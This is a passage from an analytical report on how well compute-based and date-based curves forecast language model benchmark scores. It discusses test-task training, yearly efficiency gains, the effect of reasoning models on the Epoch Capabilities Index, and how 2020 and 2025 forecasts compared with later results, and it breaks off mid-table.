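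A small coverage error does not mean that the curve can predict a single model's score. Even with a pinball loss of 0.0049, models below the curve could fall almost 25 points short of it on average. Someone who knows only a model's compute can use the curve as a rough upper limit on its score, but the model may well score far lower.

### How much the tests cover

Zhang and colleagues tested only levels of compute that the earlier period had covered, so their results are evidence about whether a curve holds over time, not whether it holds for larger models. Each test also covers only the quarter after the fitting period, and successive periods share many base models. Llama-3 8B was the base of 167 models in the first period and 197 in the last. Among the last quarter's models whose base the paper lists, most came from base models that had also been common in the quarter before. A new version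 of an old base model can reflect improvements in post-training, but not in pre-training.

Post-training adds most to a base model's score on MATH Level 5 and IFEval, whereas base models are already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro. Better post-training methods would therefore raise the boundary mainly on maths and instruction following, which is where it rose.

The stability may also depend on the choice of benchmarks. On the first version of the leaderboard, the boundary for GSM8K rose a lot between the first two periods. By the third period, scores on all six benchmarks had levelled off, and more compute brought little or no gain except on MMLU. Zhang and colleagues suspect that those benchmarks were too old or that their questions had leaked into training data.

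### Models released up to March 2026

Zhang and colleagues also ran a longer test on about 2,400 open models that were not on the leaderboard, evaluating them with the leaderboard's procedure. The models date from April 2024 to March 2026, so some came out a year after the last fitting period. The old boundaries were still above the best scores on most benchmarks, and the main exceptions were again on MATH Level 5.

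This extends the evidence from three months to about a year, but few of the models are built on new base models. In a breakdown of 1,346 of them by base model, the three newest families named (Qwen3-4B, Gemma-3 1B and SmolLM3-3B) account for only 171. None of the named families has more than 34 billion parameters. As in the shorter tests, a boundary that stays above every new score could be too high.

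On MATH Level 5, the boundary rose mainly at high compute, with little sign of improvement at lower compute. Moving the whole curve sideways could not correct for such a change. This pattern would fit the finding in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that some innovations save more compute in larger models, although that work measured pre-training.

Zhang and colleagues also fitted a boundary that depends on the number of parameters and the release date. For models with 13 billion parameters, it rises from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 between the earliest and latest dates in the data, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. These increases are much larger than the drift at equal compute, partly because developers now train models of a given size on far more text, which raises the later models' compute, and partly because the comparison covers a longer period.

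### Training on the test task

Newer models can score higher at the same compute because their developers prepare them for the kinds of questions used in benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish this from training on leaked test questions. A model trained on thousands of other multiple-choice questions can do better on MMLU without having been trained on any MMLU questions. Technical reports began to describe such practices in late 2023. The developers of Qwen 1.5 mixed examples of instructions and answers into pre-training, and those of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their training text partly by checking which mixtures gave better benchmark scores.

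To measure the effect, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues took 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters and fitted

score = chance level + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

where N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. The score stays at chance until log compute reaches c and then rises in a straight line. The coefficient θ is the average advantage of newer models at equal compute. It was 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K.

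They then trained every model on the same extra data before testing it again. For MMLU, the data was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, it was about 600,000 maths examples. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the gap shrank to about half a point on both benchmarks, too small to distinguish from zero.

The settings for this extra training may have happened to suit older models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore repeated the MMLU test using the best of several learning rates for each newer model and the standard ones for older models. The gap was still only half a point. They also gave the extra training to older models alone, which then scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K than without it. These gains are close to the newer models' original advantage.

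Newer models' advantage depends on the answer format. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, they had no advantage under the usual procedure, which compares the probabilities of the answer texts, but they were 11 to 12 points ahead when the researchers listed the options and asked for a letter. On MMLU, switching from letters to probabilities cut their advantage to less than one point. Leaked questions would probably have helped in both formats, so these results are further evidence that the advantage comes from practice with multiple-choice questions.

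On five of the six benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues used, the extra training reduced the gap but did not always remove it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues left out the sixth, IFEval, because they were testing base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions.

| Benchmark | Newer models' advantage | After the same extra training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 3.6 points | 2.4 points |
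| BBH | 2.5 points | 1.5 points |
| MATH Level 5 | 1.6 points | 1.3 points |
| MuSR | 1.5 points | 0.0 points |
| GPQA | 1.4 points | 0.2 points |

The remaining gaps on MMLU-Pro and MATH Level 5 are statistically significant, possibly because the extra training was a poor match for these two benchmarks. MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, while most of the practice questions had four. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the gap fell from 4.9 to 1.6 points and was no longer significant.

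The advantages in the table are compatible with the stable boundaries for MMLU-Pro, BBH, MuSR and GPQA, because the two studies compare different things. Zhang and colleagues' first period pools all models up to June 2024, so it already includes models from after the change in late 2023. Their boundary also describes the top 2% of a large number of further-trained models, many of which were probably trained on tasks like those in the benchmarks, much as the base models were in the extra training. Ordinary chat training would not fully explain the difference, because Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern in 36 instruction-tuned and chat models.

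A newer model can be an improvement even if it only matches an older model's score at equal raw compute. After the extra training, Llama 3 8B scored about as well as Llama 2 70B, and the two took similar amounts of raw compute to train. But Llama 3 8B needs much less compute to run, and its scaled compute, calculated with the formula and constants from the second section, is only about a sixth of Llama 2 70B's. A comparison at equal scaled compute would therefore still have favoured the newer model.

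The extra training also helps with forecasting. Among the older models, a straight line in log compute explained 63% of the variation in MMLU scores before the extra training and 95% after training on 64,000 examples. The compute at which scores start to rise above chance fell from 1.3 × 10^22 to 5.6 × 10^20 FLOP, so smaller models became useful for the fit. However, the forecast is for a model's score after the extra training, which may differ from the score its developer publishes. The training also requires access to every model's weights.

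Leaked questions could still explain some of the drift in maths. Zhang and colleagues looked for leaks by predicting scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from scores on an older maths benchmark, MATH-500. Models released after the competition could have trained on its questions. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities — reproduction* reports that these models scored 0.58 logits higher than their MATH-500 results implied, enough to raise a score from 50% to 64%. With only 90 models, this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.15), so the test is inconclusive.

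### The yearly fall in required compute

Drift can be described more broadly as the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability. Ho and colleagues estimate this fall at about sixfold, with a range from 1 (no fall) to 50. They model capability as k × ln C + b, where C is compute, and in their central estimate b rises by 0.297 a year. A forecast that uses today's b for a model released a year later would therefore be too low by 0.297 at any level of compute, which is slightly less than the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 on their scale.

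Fitting the curve to models of all ages hides part of this error, because the slope then includes some of the gain from better methods. Ho and colleagues got a slope of 0.22 from all models, compared with 0.168 within families. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth in the training compute of the largest models at about five times a year. At that rate, the pooled slope implies a yearly gain of 0.22 × ln 5 = 0.35 units, which is still below the 0.55 that Ho and colleagues measured at the frontier. The within-family slope plus the yearly rise in b implies 0.168 × ln 5 + 0.297 = 0.57, which is close to the measured gain.

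The same reasoning applies to a benchmark score. If the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor r each year, a model released t years after the fitting data performs like an older model with r^t times as much compute:

score = σ(a + b × (log10 C + t × log10 r))

where b is again the slope of the sigmoid. A compute-only forecast leaves out the last term and is therefore too low by b × t × log10 r logits. The toy curve from the first section has a slope of 0.85 and predicts 70% at 10^25 FLOP. The table shows what a model with that compute would really score if it came out later.

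| Yearly fall in required compute | Score three months later | Score one year later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% |
| 6 times | 73% | 82% |
| 10 times | 74% | 85% |
| 50 times | 77% | 91% |

A sixfold yearly fall in required compute would therefore move the score by only 3 points in a quarter, even near the steep part of the curve, so the quarterly tests by Zhang and colleagues are a weak check for it. Their test on models from up to March 2026 is harder, because a year of such progress should be visible in the scores. The boundary still held on most benchmarks, which suggests that no single yearly factor applies to every task. Required compute may have fallen quickly for maths and slowly for knowledge, where larger models keep a clear advantage. The small share of new base models in that test could also explain the result.

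Estimates of how fast the compute needed to reach a given capability falls each year vary with the method. When Ho and colleagues used the pooled slope, their estimate dropped from 6 times a year to 2.7, because some of the progress is then attributed to compute. When they looked for later models that matched an earlier one with less compute, the yearly factor ranged from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used a similar approach with a different capability index and estimated a factor of 60.

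Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review from February 2026, gives a best guess that compute efficiency improves 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. This estimate also includes compute used after pre-training. Epoch AI argues that much of the gain comes from better data, including text written by larger models. As with Phi-2, the compute figure for a small model trained on such text leaves out the larger model's compute, so the small model looks more efficient than it was. Developers who train for benchmarks could also make progress look faster than it is. A forecast of benchmark scores still has to account for these gains, because they raise the scores.

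Adding a yearly correction to a compute curve should therefore reduce its downward bias on average, but the size of the correction is very uncertain. In the toy example, the range given by Ho and colleagues corresponds to any score from 70% to 91% after one year. Refitting the curve often is safer when new models are available to test. Zhang and colleagues recovered nearly the same boundaries with about 20% of the usual testing cost, or 5% for GPQA and MuSR, by choosing models that were spread across the compute range and most informative about the shape of the curve.

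## What changed when reasoning models arrived?

A yearly correction for better methods works only while they improve at a fairly steady pace. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. Developers train such models, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a long chain of thought before answering. Reasoning models scored much higher than earlier models with the same pre-training compute, and the best scores then rose about twice as fast as before. Developers published compute figures for few of the new models, and nobody seems to have tested directly how badly a compute curve would have predicted their scores.

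### What the compute axis leaves out

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model marks them, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. This takes compute, but it comes after pre-training, so the usual figure excludes it. Long answers also take compute. That cost, called inference compute, arises each time someone uses the model, so no training figure includes it. A fuller version of the compute curve would be

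logit(score) = a + b × log10 C + r + i

where r is the gain from reinforcement learning and i is the gain from longer answers. A curve on C alone forecasts well only if r and i are about the same for the new models as for the old ones.

Adding the reinforcement learning operations to C would not solve the problem. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* puts reinforcement learning at 3.75% of pre-training compute for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early open reasoning model. Including it increases the model's C by 0.016 orders of magnitude. With the toy curve's slope of 0.85, that raises the forecast by at most 0.3 percentage points.

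Reinforcement learning could instead have a curve of its own. The same paper fits

score = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

where C is now the reinforcement learning compute, R0 is the score before this phase and A is the ceiling. Half of the possible gain arrives at Cmid, and B sets the steepness. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run closely predicted the model's scores up to 100,000 GPU-hours. That is only a doubling, within a single run and on held-out problems from the training collection. The ceiling also depends on the recipe. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised A from 0.52 to 0.61, so even someone who knew the reinforcement learning compute of a future model could not read its score off a general curve. And *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* reports that this compute grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and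 o3, so r has probably kept changing since the first reasoning models.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Measuring the change across many models requires a scale that does not run out. Most benchmarks last only a year or two before the best models score near the maximum. Ho and colleagues joined 38 benchmarks into one scale by assuming

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Each model has one capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it.

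Models that share no benchmark can be compared through other models whose benchmarks overlap with theirs. Suppose two tests both have a slope of 1. Model A scores 50% on the easy test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty, which we set to 0. Model B scores 88% on the easy test, so its capability is 2. It scores 12% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is 4. Model C has taken only the hard test and scores 50%, so its capability is also 4. In practice, a program fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by minimising the squared errors over 1,324 scores. The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary, so Ho and colleagues fixed them with one benchmark, WinoGrande.

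The fit uses neither release dates nor compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores themselves. The fit assumes that a single number can describe a model, which is only roughly true. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

Epoch AI maintains an up-to-date version of this method, called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150, which makes one of Ho's units worth about 24 points. When the index launched, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. New data changes the fit, so a model's score can shift slightly after publication even if nobody has retested it.

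Epoch AI's capability index now uses 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models, according to its methodology page. If a model has several settings for how long it thinks, the index uses its highest score on each benchmark. The capability score therefore includes gains from longer thinking, which can't be separated from gains from training with the index alone.

### The shift at equal compute

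The cleanest evidence of a shift comes from pairs of models that share a base model. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 from the same base model as its ordinary chat model V3. In July 2025, Alibaba released a "thinking" and an "instruct" version of Qwen3-235B on the same day. The scores below are from data that Epoch AI accessed on 1 September 2026.

| Base model | Ordinary version | Reasoning version | Difference |
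|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 133.1 | 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 139.0 | 144.8 | 5.7 |

The 90% intervals do not overlap in either pair. On the central estimates of Ho and colleagues, a gain of 6.6 points is equivalent to using about five times as much pre-training compute. In the toy example, a model forecast to score 70% would score 81% with a gain of that size.

A compute curve at that time had other sources of error besides reasoning. Training V3's base model, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of the compute for Llama 3.1 405B. R1 scores 10.8 points higher than that Llama model. V3 scores about 4 points higher than Llama, although their intervals overlap, and reasoning training accounts for the rest of R1's lead.

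Predictions from compute can also rank two reasoning models in the wrong order. Ho and colleagues note that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. A compute curve with their central slope would have put GPT-5 about 6 points below Grok 4, but GPT-5 scored 3 points higher.

### The September 2024 hindcast

A forecast based on time instead of compute would also have been too low. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to the capabilities of frontier models up to the start of September 2024 and extended it over the following year. They report that the line slightly underestimated progress. Every model that set a new record after the cutoff was a reasoning model.

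They deliberately set this cutoff at the introduction of reasoning models and call it "in some sense maximally pessimistic". Because the choice is unfavorable to the method, the error is closer to a worst case than to a typical one.

They show the miss on a chart but give no figure for the error. A rough reconstruction from Epoch AI's September 2026 scores suggests that the size of the miss depends heavily on where the line starts. Both lines below run through the record-setting models up to June 2024, ending with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

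| First model in the fit | Fitted growth per year | Forecast for August 2025 | GPT-5's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.3 points | 131 | 150 |
| LLaMA-65B (February 2023) | 9.3 points | 140 | 150 |

LLaMA-65B held the record for 18 days, and only because the index leaves out models from before 2023. Including LLaMA-65B gives the line a low starting point and makes it much steeper, but the forecast for GPT-5 is still 10 points too low, or about eight months of progress at the pace since September 2024. "Slightly" seems too weak a word for the error at the end of the year, although the scores have changed a little since Ho and colleagues did their test. The word fits the first months better, since the same line is about 5 points too low for o1-mini.

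When Ho and colleagues added their sparse results from before 2023, the overall trend flattened from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year, and the hindcast fell further below the real scores.

### Did reasoning models cause the speed-up?

Ho and colleagues also built a detector for accelerations. It fits two straight line segments to the capabilities of frontier models over time, choosing the date when the slope changes, and reports an acceleration if the later slope is more than twice the earlier one. On the real data, it places the change in April 2024. Growth rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a factor of 1.95, just below the threshold.

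An alarm would have been weak evidence of acceleration anyway. In synthetic data with no acceleration, the detector raised a false alarm in 38% of runs on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and length of the data. If a real acceleration is as likely as not and the detector catches every one, an alarm raises the probability of acceleration from 50% to only 72%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the detector to flag possible accelerations and then looking for other evidence to confirm them.

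Some other evidence also suggests that progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021 and found that it grew by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Epoch also found that METR's time horizon began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. The two results are not independent, because they cover many of the same models and the index now includes METR's results.

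The bend falls in April 2024, five months before o1-preview, which counts against the idea that reasoning models caused the speed-up. But a sudden jump can make this kind of detector place the bend too early. In Epoch AI's data of September 2026, the trend line for reasoning models starts 4.7 points above the line for other models and rises 7.8 points a year faster, so the two lines would meet in early February 2024 if extended backwards. A fit whose two segments must join, as they do in the synthetic data, may therefore place the bend well before the models that caused it.

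A better reason for doubt is that progress also sped up among models without reasoning. Claude 3 Opus, released at the end of February 2024, scored 126.5, and GPT-4.5, released almost exactly a year later, scored 137.6. Epoch AI counts neither as a reasoning model. The gain was 11 points in that year, compared with 0.3 points between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus in the year before. Each score is uncertain by several points, but the difference is large enough to suggest that something besides reasoning was speeding up progress in 2024.

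Developers' growing attention to benchmarks could have contributed. To test this, Ho and colleagues estimated capabilities separately from benchmarks that large developers report and from benchmarks they do not. The estimates from reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, or about 3 index points. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences this large, so the test neither establishes the effect nor rules it out.

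Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a method closer to forecasting, an expanding-window backtest that adds one model at a time. It compared eight curves over time on four measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined maths score, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The researchers decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their error over the next six months.

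On the first three measures, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models jumped once and then improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the growth rate remains uncertain. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a bend reliably.

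The two-line curve uses information that no forecaster had in mid-2024. Forecasters would not have known that a new kind of model was coming, and fitting a separate line for reasoning models requires at least two of them. The curve's low error is therefore better evidence that it fits the scores than that anyone could have predicted them.

Even if the division is real, the test does not show what caused it. Greater inference compute, heavier use of reinforcement learning and models that produce chains of thought all arrived within a few months. The three measures on which progress sped up also lean towards maths and programming, where a program can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Reasoning training probably explains much of the speed-up, but the evidence does not show how much.

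### Which predictors each change affects

A forecaster needs to distinguish a jump in scores at equal compute from faster score growth over time and from missing compute figures, because each affects forecasts differently.

| Change | Curve on pre-training compute | Curve on release date | Other benchmark scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher scores at equal compute | too low for reasoning models | too low by the size of the jump | small error if all benchmarks gain alike |
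| Faster growth over time | too low only for growth that pre-training compute does not explain | too low by more each year | small error if all benchmarks gain alike |
| Missing compute figures | no forecast or test possible for many models | no effect | no effect |

Refitting corrects for a jump in scores fairly quickly, because a few new models are enough to estimate a new intercept. A change in slope takes longer to measure. Better fitting cannot make up for missing compute figures, and even a published figure can leave out the compute used to generate synthetic training text, as with Phi-2. Ho and colleagues point out that this omission may now affect frontier models too, since o3 may have learned partly from GPT-4.5's outputs.

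Predictions from other benchmark scores avoid most of these problems, since a model's scores already reflect its reasoning training. They can still be wrong when a model's gains are concentrated in a few subjects. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports a general score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with 170 on maths benchmarks and 164 on software engineering. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 has a lower general score (164) but a higher software engineering score (167). A forecast based on the general score would therefore rank the two models in the wrong order on software engineering.

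### What compute still explains

Pre-training compute still helped predict benchmark scores. On GPQA Diamond, a particularly hard subset of GPQA's science questions, Epoch AI found that most models below 10^24 FLOP score near chance, and that above this level scores rise by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, the increase is about 17 points, but scores vary much more around the trend. The analysis covers models up to about the start of 2025 and excludes o1 and other top performers whose compute is unknown.

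MATH Level 5 scores differ widely among models with about the same training compute, even those that do not use long reasoning. Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5-72B came out between April and September 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that each took close to 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

| Model | Release | MATH Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | July 2024 | 39% |
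| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 58% |

At 17 points per tenfold increase in compute, the gap between the lowest and highest scores corresponds to a more than hundredfold difference in compute. The two Llama models, both released before o1-mini, are 17 points apart, which is the gap predicted for a tenfold difference. A compute curve for competition maths was therefore already unreliable before o1-mini scored 81% on the same test.

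Zhang and colleagues fitted their capability boundary to frontier models, including closed models with estimated compute. GPQA Diamond scores again rose clearly with compute, and a sigmoid described them about as well as a more flexible curve. They found no pattern of improvement with compute on MATH Level 5 or a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition. They credit the data to Epoch AI in the text but to two other websites in the chart's caption, so it is unclear exactly which models the result covers.

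The absence of a pattern does not contradict the 17-point slope if the later data include more reasoning models. Once models of many sizes score close to the maximum on a maths benchmark, extra compute can't raise scores much. GPQA Diamond depends more on knowledge, and larger models keep an advantage on knowledge in the leaderboard data too. The contrast is evidence that reasoning training weakened the link between compute and scores much more on some benchmarks than on others. Zhang and colleagues fitted the frontier curves to all the available models and held none out by date, so the contrast does not test forecasts.

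No one appears to have published a backtest that fits a compute-only curve to pre-o1 models and scores it on the frontier reasoning models that followed. The closest is the longer test by Zhang and colleagues on open models up to March 2026, where the old boundaries mostly held. It includes the Qwen3 and GPT-OSS families, but the paper does not report results for reasoning models separately. The leaderboard's procedure also predates reasoning models, so it may not have allowed their usual long answers. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well a compute curve would have predicted the scores of o3 or GPT-5.

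A better test would use open reasoning models such as R1, whose developers publish parameter counts and the number of training tokens. It would show how large the shift is at equal pre-training compute. Testing the fuller formula would also require reinforcement learning compute and answer length, and developers rarely report both.

### The trend up to November 2026

After the break, the index again followed a straight line. In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted one line to the 13 reasoning models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5. The line rises 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the ten record-setting models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 that Epoch AI counts as non-reasoning. None of the 13 models lies more than 2.2 points from the line, but because all of them were used to fit it, this shows only how well the line describes past scores.

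The months after June 2026 provide a small test on later models. Epoch AI extended the trend line and gave a 90% prediction interval for the next record, which allows for both uncertainty in the scores and scatter around the trend. GPT-6 Astra is missing from the 1 September data, so it probably came out between then and early November. The line rose from 165 to 168 over that period, so the model's score of 166 is within 2 points of the forecast for any of those dates.

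Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did not fit the trend as well. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that it set a record score of 174 in early November, above what the trend from before GPT-6 Astra predicted. That trend gives about 168 for that date, with an interval from 164 to 174, so the score is 6 points above the central forecast and at the top of the interval. At 14 points a year, the trend would have reached 174 about five months later. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, names Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two models on the index.

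The line for non-reasoning models, extended to the same date, would have reached only 146, which is 28 points below Fable 5.2's score. About 5 of those points come from the jump in September 2024, 17 from faster growth since then, and 6 from Fable 5.2's lead over the newer trend. For a forecast two years ahead, the faster growth mattered more than the jump.

Part of the 6-point lead could come from refitting the index. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored 161.1 in the 1 September data and 162 when Lee compared it with GPT-6 Astra. The interval also applies to the next record-setting model, and the chance that at least one record exceeds it grows with the number of records. One score at the upper edge is not enough to distinguish luck from another jump or a steeper slope.

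## How did forecasts published in advance compare with later scores?

A forecast published before the models exist is a stricter test than a backtest, because its author cannot know which benchmarks will stay useful or when the trend will change. An early forecast based on compute was about right on average. A set of forecasts from February 2025, based on release dates, was somewhat too high in one case and far too low in the others that can be scored.

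### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

In 2020, OpenAI reported the benchmark scores of eight models of different sizes, the largest being GPT-3. Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) extended the trend in these scores to larger models. Finnveden related the scores to loss rather than model size, then used OpenAI's formula for loss to estimate how much compute each further improvement would take. A curve of score against model size would have understated the gains from scaling, because OpenAI had trained all eight models on 300 billion tokens, far more than was efficient for the small ones. Finnveden scaled the scores so that 0 was random guessing and 1 was the best achievable result, though the value used for the best result was partly a guess.

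Most scores had not yet begun to flatten, so the data could not show where they would. Finnveden drew both straight lines and sigmoids, and thought the sigmoids made a more sensible central forecast. Finnveden concluded that near-maximum scores would take at least 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, or about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and more likely 100,000 to a million times. Better methods might lower these compute requirements by about a factor of ten.

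The first check came in April 2022, when Google published results for PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters trained on 780 billion tokens. Training it took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, eight times GPT-3's compute. In *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* (2022), Finnveden compared PaLM's scores with sigmoids fitted only to the GPT-3 models. PaLM's average score was right on the curve. It scored above the curve for SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and below the curves for sentence completion, pronoun and question-answering tasks.

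Finnveden gave little weight to the average because it depends on an arbitrary choice to count every category equally. PaLM also came two years after GPT-3, and better methods should have raised its score above the curve, which does not account for them. A score exactly on the curve could therefore mean that scaling alone improved performance slightly less than expected.

Finnveden repeated the exercise in May 2023 with PaLM-2 and GPT-4. By then, Hoffmann and colleagues had shown how to reach the same loss with less compute, so Finnveden used their formula for the compute axis. This change alone made the curves predict faster progress.

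| Model | Training compute | Multiple of GPT-3's | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 8 | on the curve |
| PaLM-2 | about 7 × 10^24 FLOP | 23 | slightly above or below, depending on the compute estimate |
| GPT-4 | about 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 63 | on the curve |

The compute figure for PaLM-2 comes from a press leak, and Finnveden considered anything from 3.9 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP plausible after accounting for the balance of parameters and text. OpenAI had reported GPT-4's scores on only four of the more than 20 benchmarks. GPT-4 did better than expected on ARC-Challenge, as expected on HellaSwag, and worse than expected on WinoGrande and on DROP (reading comprehension with some arithmetic).

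Only the PaLM check tested curves fitted solely to the 2020 data. Finnveden drew the 2023 curves after the new scores were public, included PaLM in the fit, and used a formula that did not exist in 2020, so the check using them is closer to a backtest. The original conversion from loss to compute would probably have underestimated GPT-4's scores, because the revised curves rise faster and GPT-4 only just matched them. The 2020 forecast of near-maximum scores is hard to settle, because results on four benchmarks are weak evidence about an average over more than 20.

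### The effect of the agent setup

The February 2025 forecasts by Pimpale and colleagues cover benchmarks for agents. An agent is a model plus a program, often called a scaffold, that lets the model run commands, edit files and receive the results. An agent's score depends on both the model and the scaffold.

Pimpale and colleagues built a deliberately simple scaffold with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, and limited each attempt to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from Python projects, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with this scaffold. The best public scaffold known to use the same model solved 62.2%. The researchers therefore published separate forecasts for simple agents and for the best agents. They fitted the first to 17 models they had tested themselves, and the second also used scores from public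 leaderboards.

In later comparisons, the effect of the setup differed greatly between models. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares a plain command-line agent with OpenAI's Codex on a related benchmark. Codex raised GPT-5.4's score from 50.5% to 54.7% and that of the small GPT-5.4 nano from 37.4% to 52.1%, which narrowed the gap between the two models from 13 points to less than 3. The older GPT-5's scores with the two setups differed by 25 points.

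A model can also score lower with a more elaborate agent. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at 82.6% with mini-SWE-agent, a minimal program whose only tool is a command line, and at 76.4% with Codex. Scores from the same tester may not be comparable over time either. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that a major upgrade to its scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026 significantly raised model scores.

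### Scores in January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues forecast January 2026 scores on SWE-bench Verified and two other benchmarks, Cybench and RE-Bench. Cybench uses tasks from professional hacking competitions, and RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning research problems. On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the starting code and 1 matches human experts.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 set the record on SWE-bench Verified, 80.9%, in November 2025, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) still gave that figure as the record on 23 February. The closest match for the simple setup is SWE-bench's own comparison of models, which uses mini-SWE-agent. Claude Opus 4.5 led that comparison with 76.8% in February 2026, according to a chart reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison. Vals AI got 76.4% for the same model with the same agent,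 a difference of two problems out of 500.

For the other two benchmarks, the outcomes come from a review by Epoch AI of the best scores at the end of 2025.

| Benchmark and setup | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast minus outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, simple agent | 54% | 76.8% | −22.8 points |
| SWE-bench Verified, best agent | 87% | 80.9% | +6.1 points |
| Cybench, simple agent | 55% | no matching score | no lower than −27 points |
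| Cybench, best agent | 66% | 82% | −16 points |
| RE-Bench, little tuning of the agent | 0.73 | 1.13 | −0.40 |

The paper's list of contributions gives the SWE-bench forecasts as 55% and 85%, which differ slightly from the figures elsewhere in the paper. Using them would change the errors by at most 2 points.

The three SWE-bench and Cybench forecasts with matching outcomes had a root mean squared error of about 16 points, compared with 9.5 points for the same method on frontier models in the backtest. This comparison is limited because the benchmarks differ and there are only three advance forecasts. The advance test was also harder in that its forecasts were made about 11 months ahead, much further than the shortest backtest windows.

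Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.13 on only five of RE-Bench's seven problems. If that figure is a plain average and the model had made no progress on the other two, its score across all seven would be 5 × 1.13 / 7 = 0.81, which is still above the forecast. However, the agent setups may not match exactly. The forecast used data from METR, which had not put much effort into getting the best out of each model.

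Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative because nearly all the models they used came from before reasoning models, and the forecasts did turn out too low. Reasoning most directly affects the simple-agent comparison on SWE-bench, because Claude Opus 4.5 used long reasoning while the forecast assumed no extra inference compute. The forecast and the later result are therefore more alike in their scaffolds than in how the models worked.

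The forecasts also implied that the best agents would still lead simple ones by 33 points on SWE-bench in January 2026, but the actual lead was about 4 points. Developers had probably trained their newer models to work well with ordinary command-line tools, so elaborate scaffolds improved scores less. The smaller benefit from scaffolds would also help explain why the forecast for the best agents was too high. If the stronger models in the fitting data had better scaffolds than the weaker ones, some of the scaffolds' effect would have been counted as improvement in the models, making the fitted curve too steep.

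### When scores crossed the thresholds

Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when scores would reach certain levels. They refitted their curves to 10,000 random resamples of the data and took the spread of the resulting dates as a 95% interval. This interval reflects how much the fit depends on which models are in the data, but not the chance that developers will change how they train models.

| Threshold | Central forecast | 95% interval | Outcome |
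|---|---|---|---|
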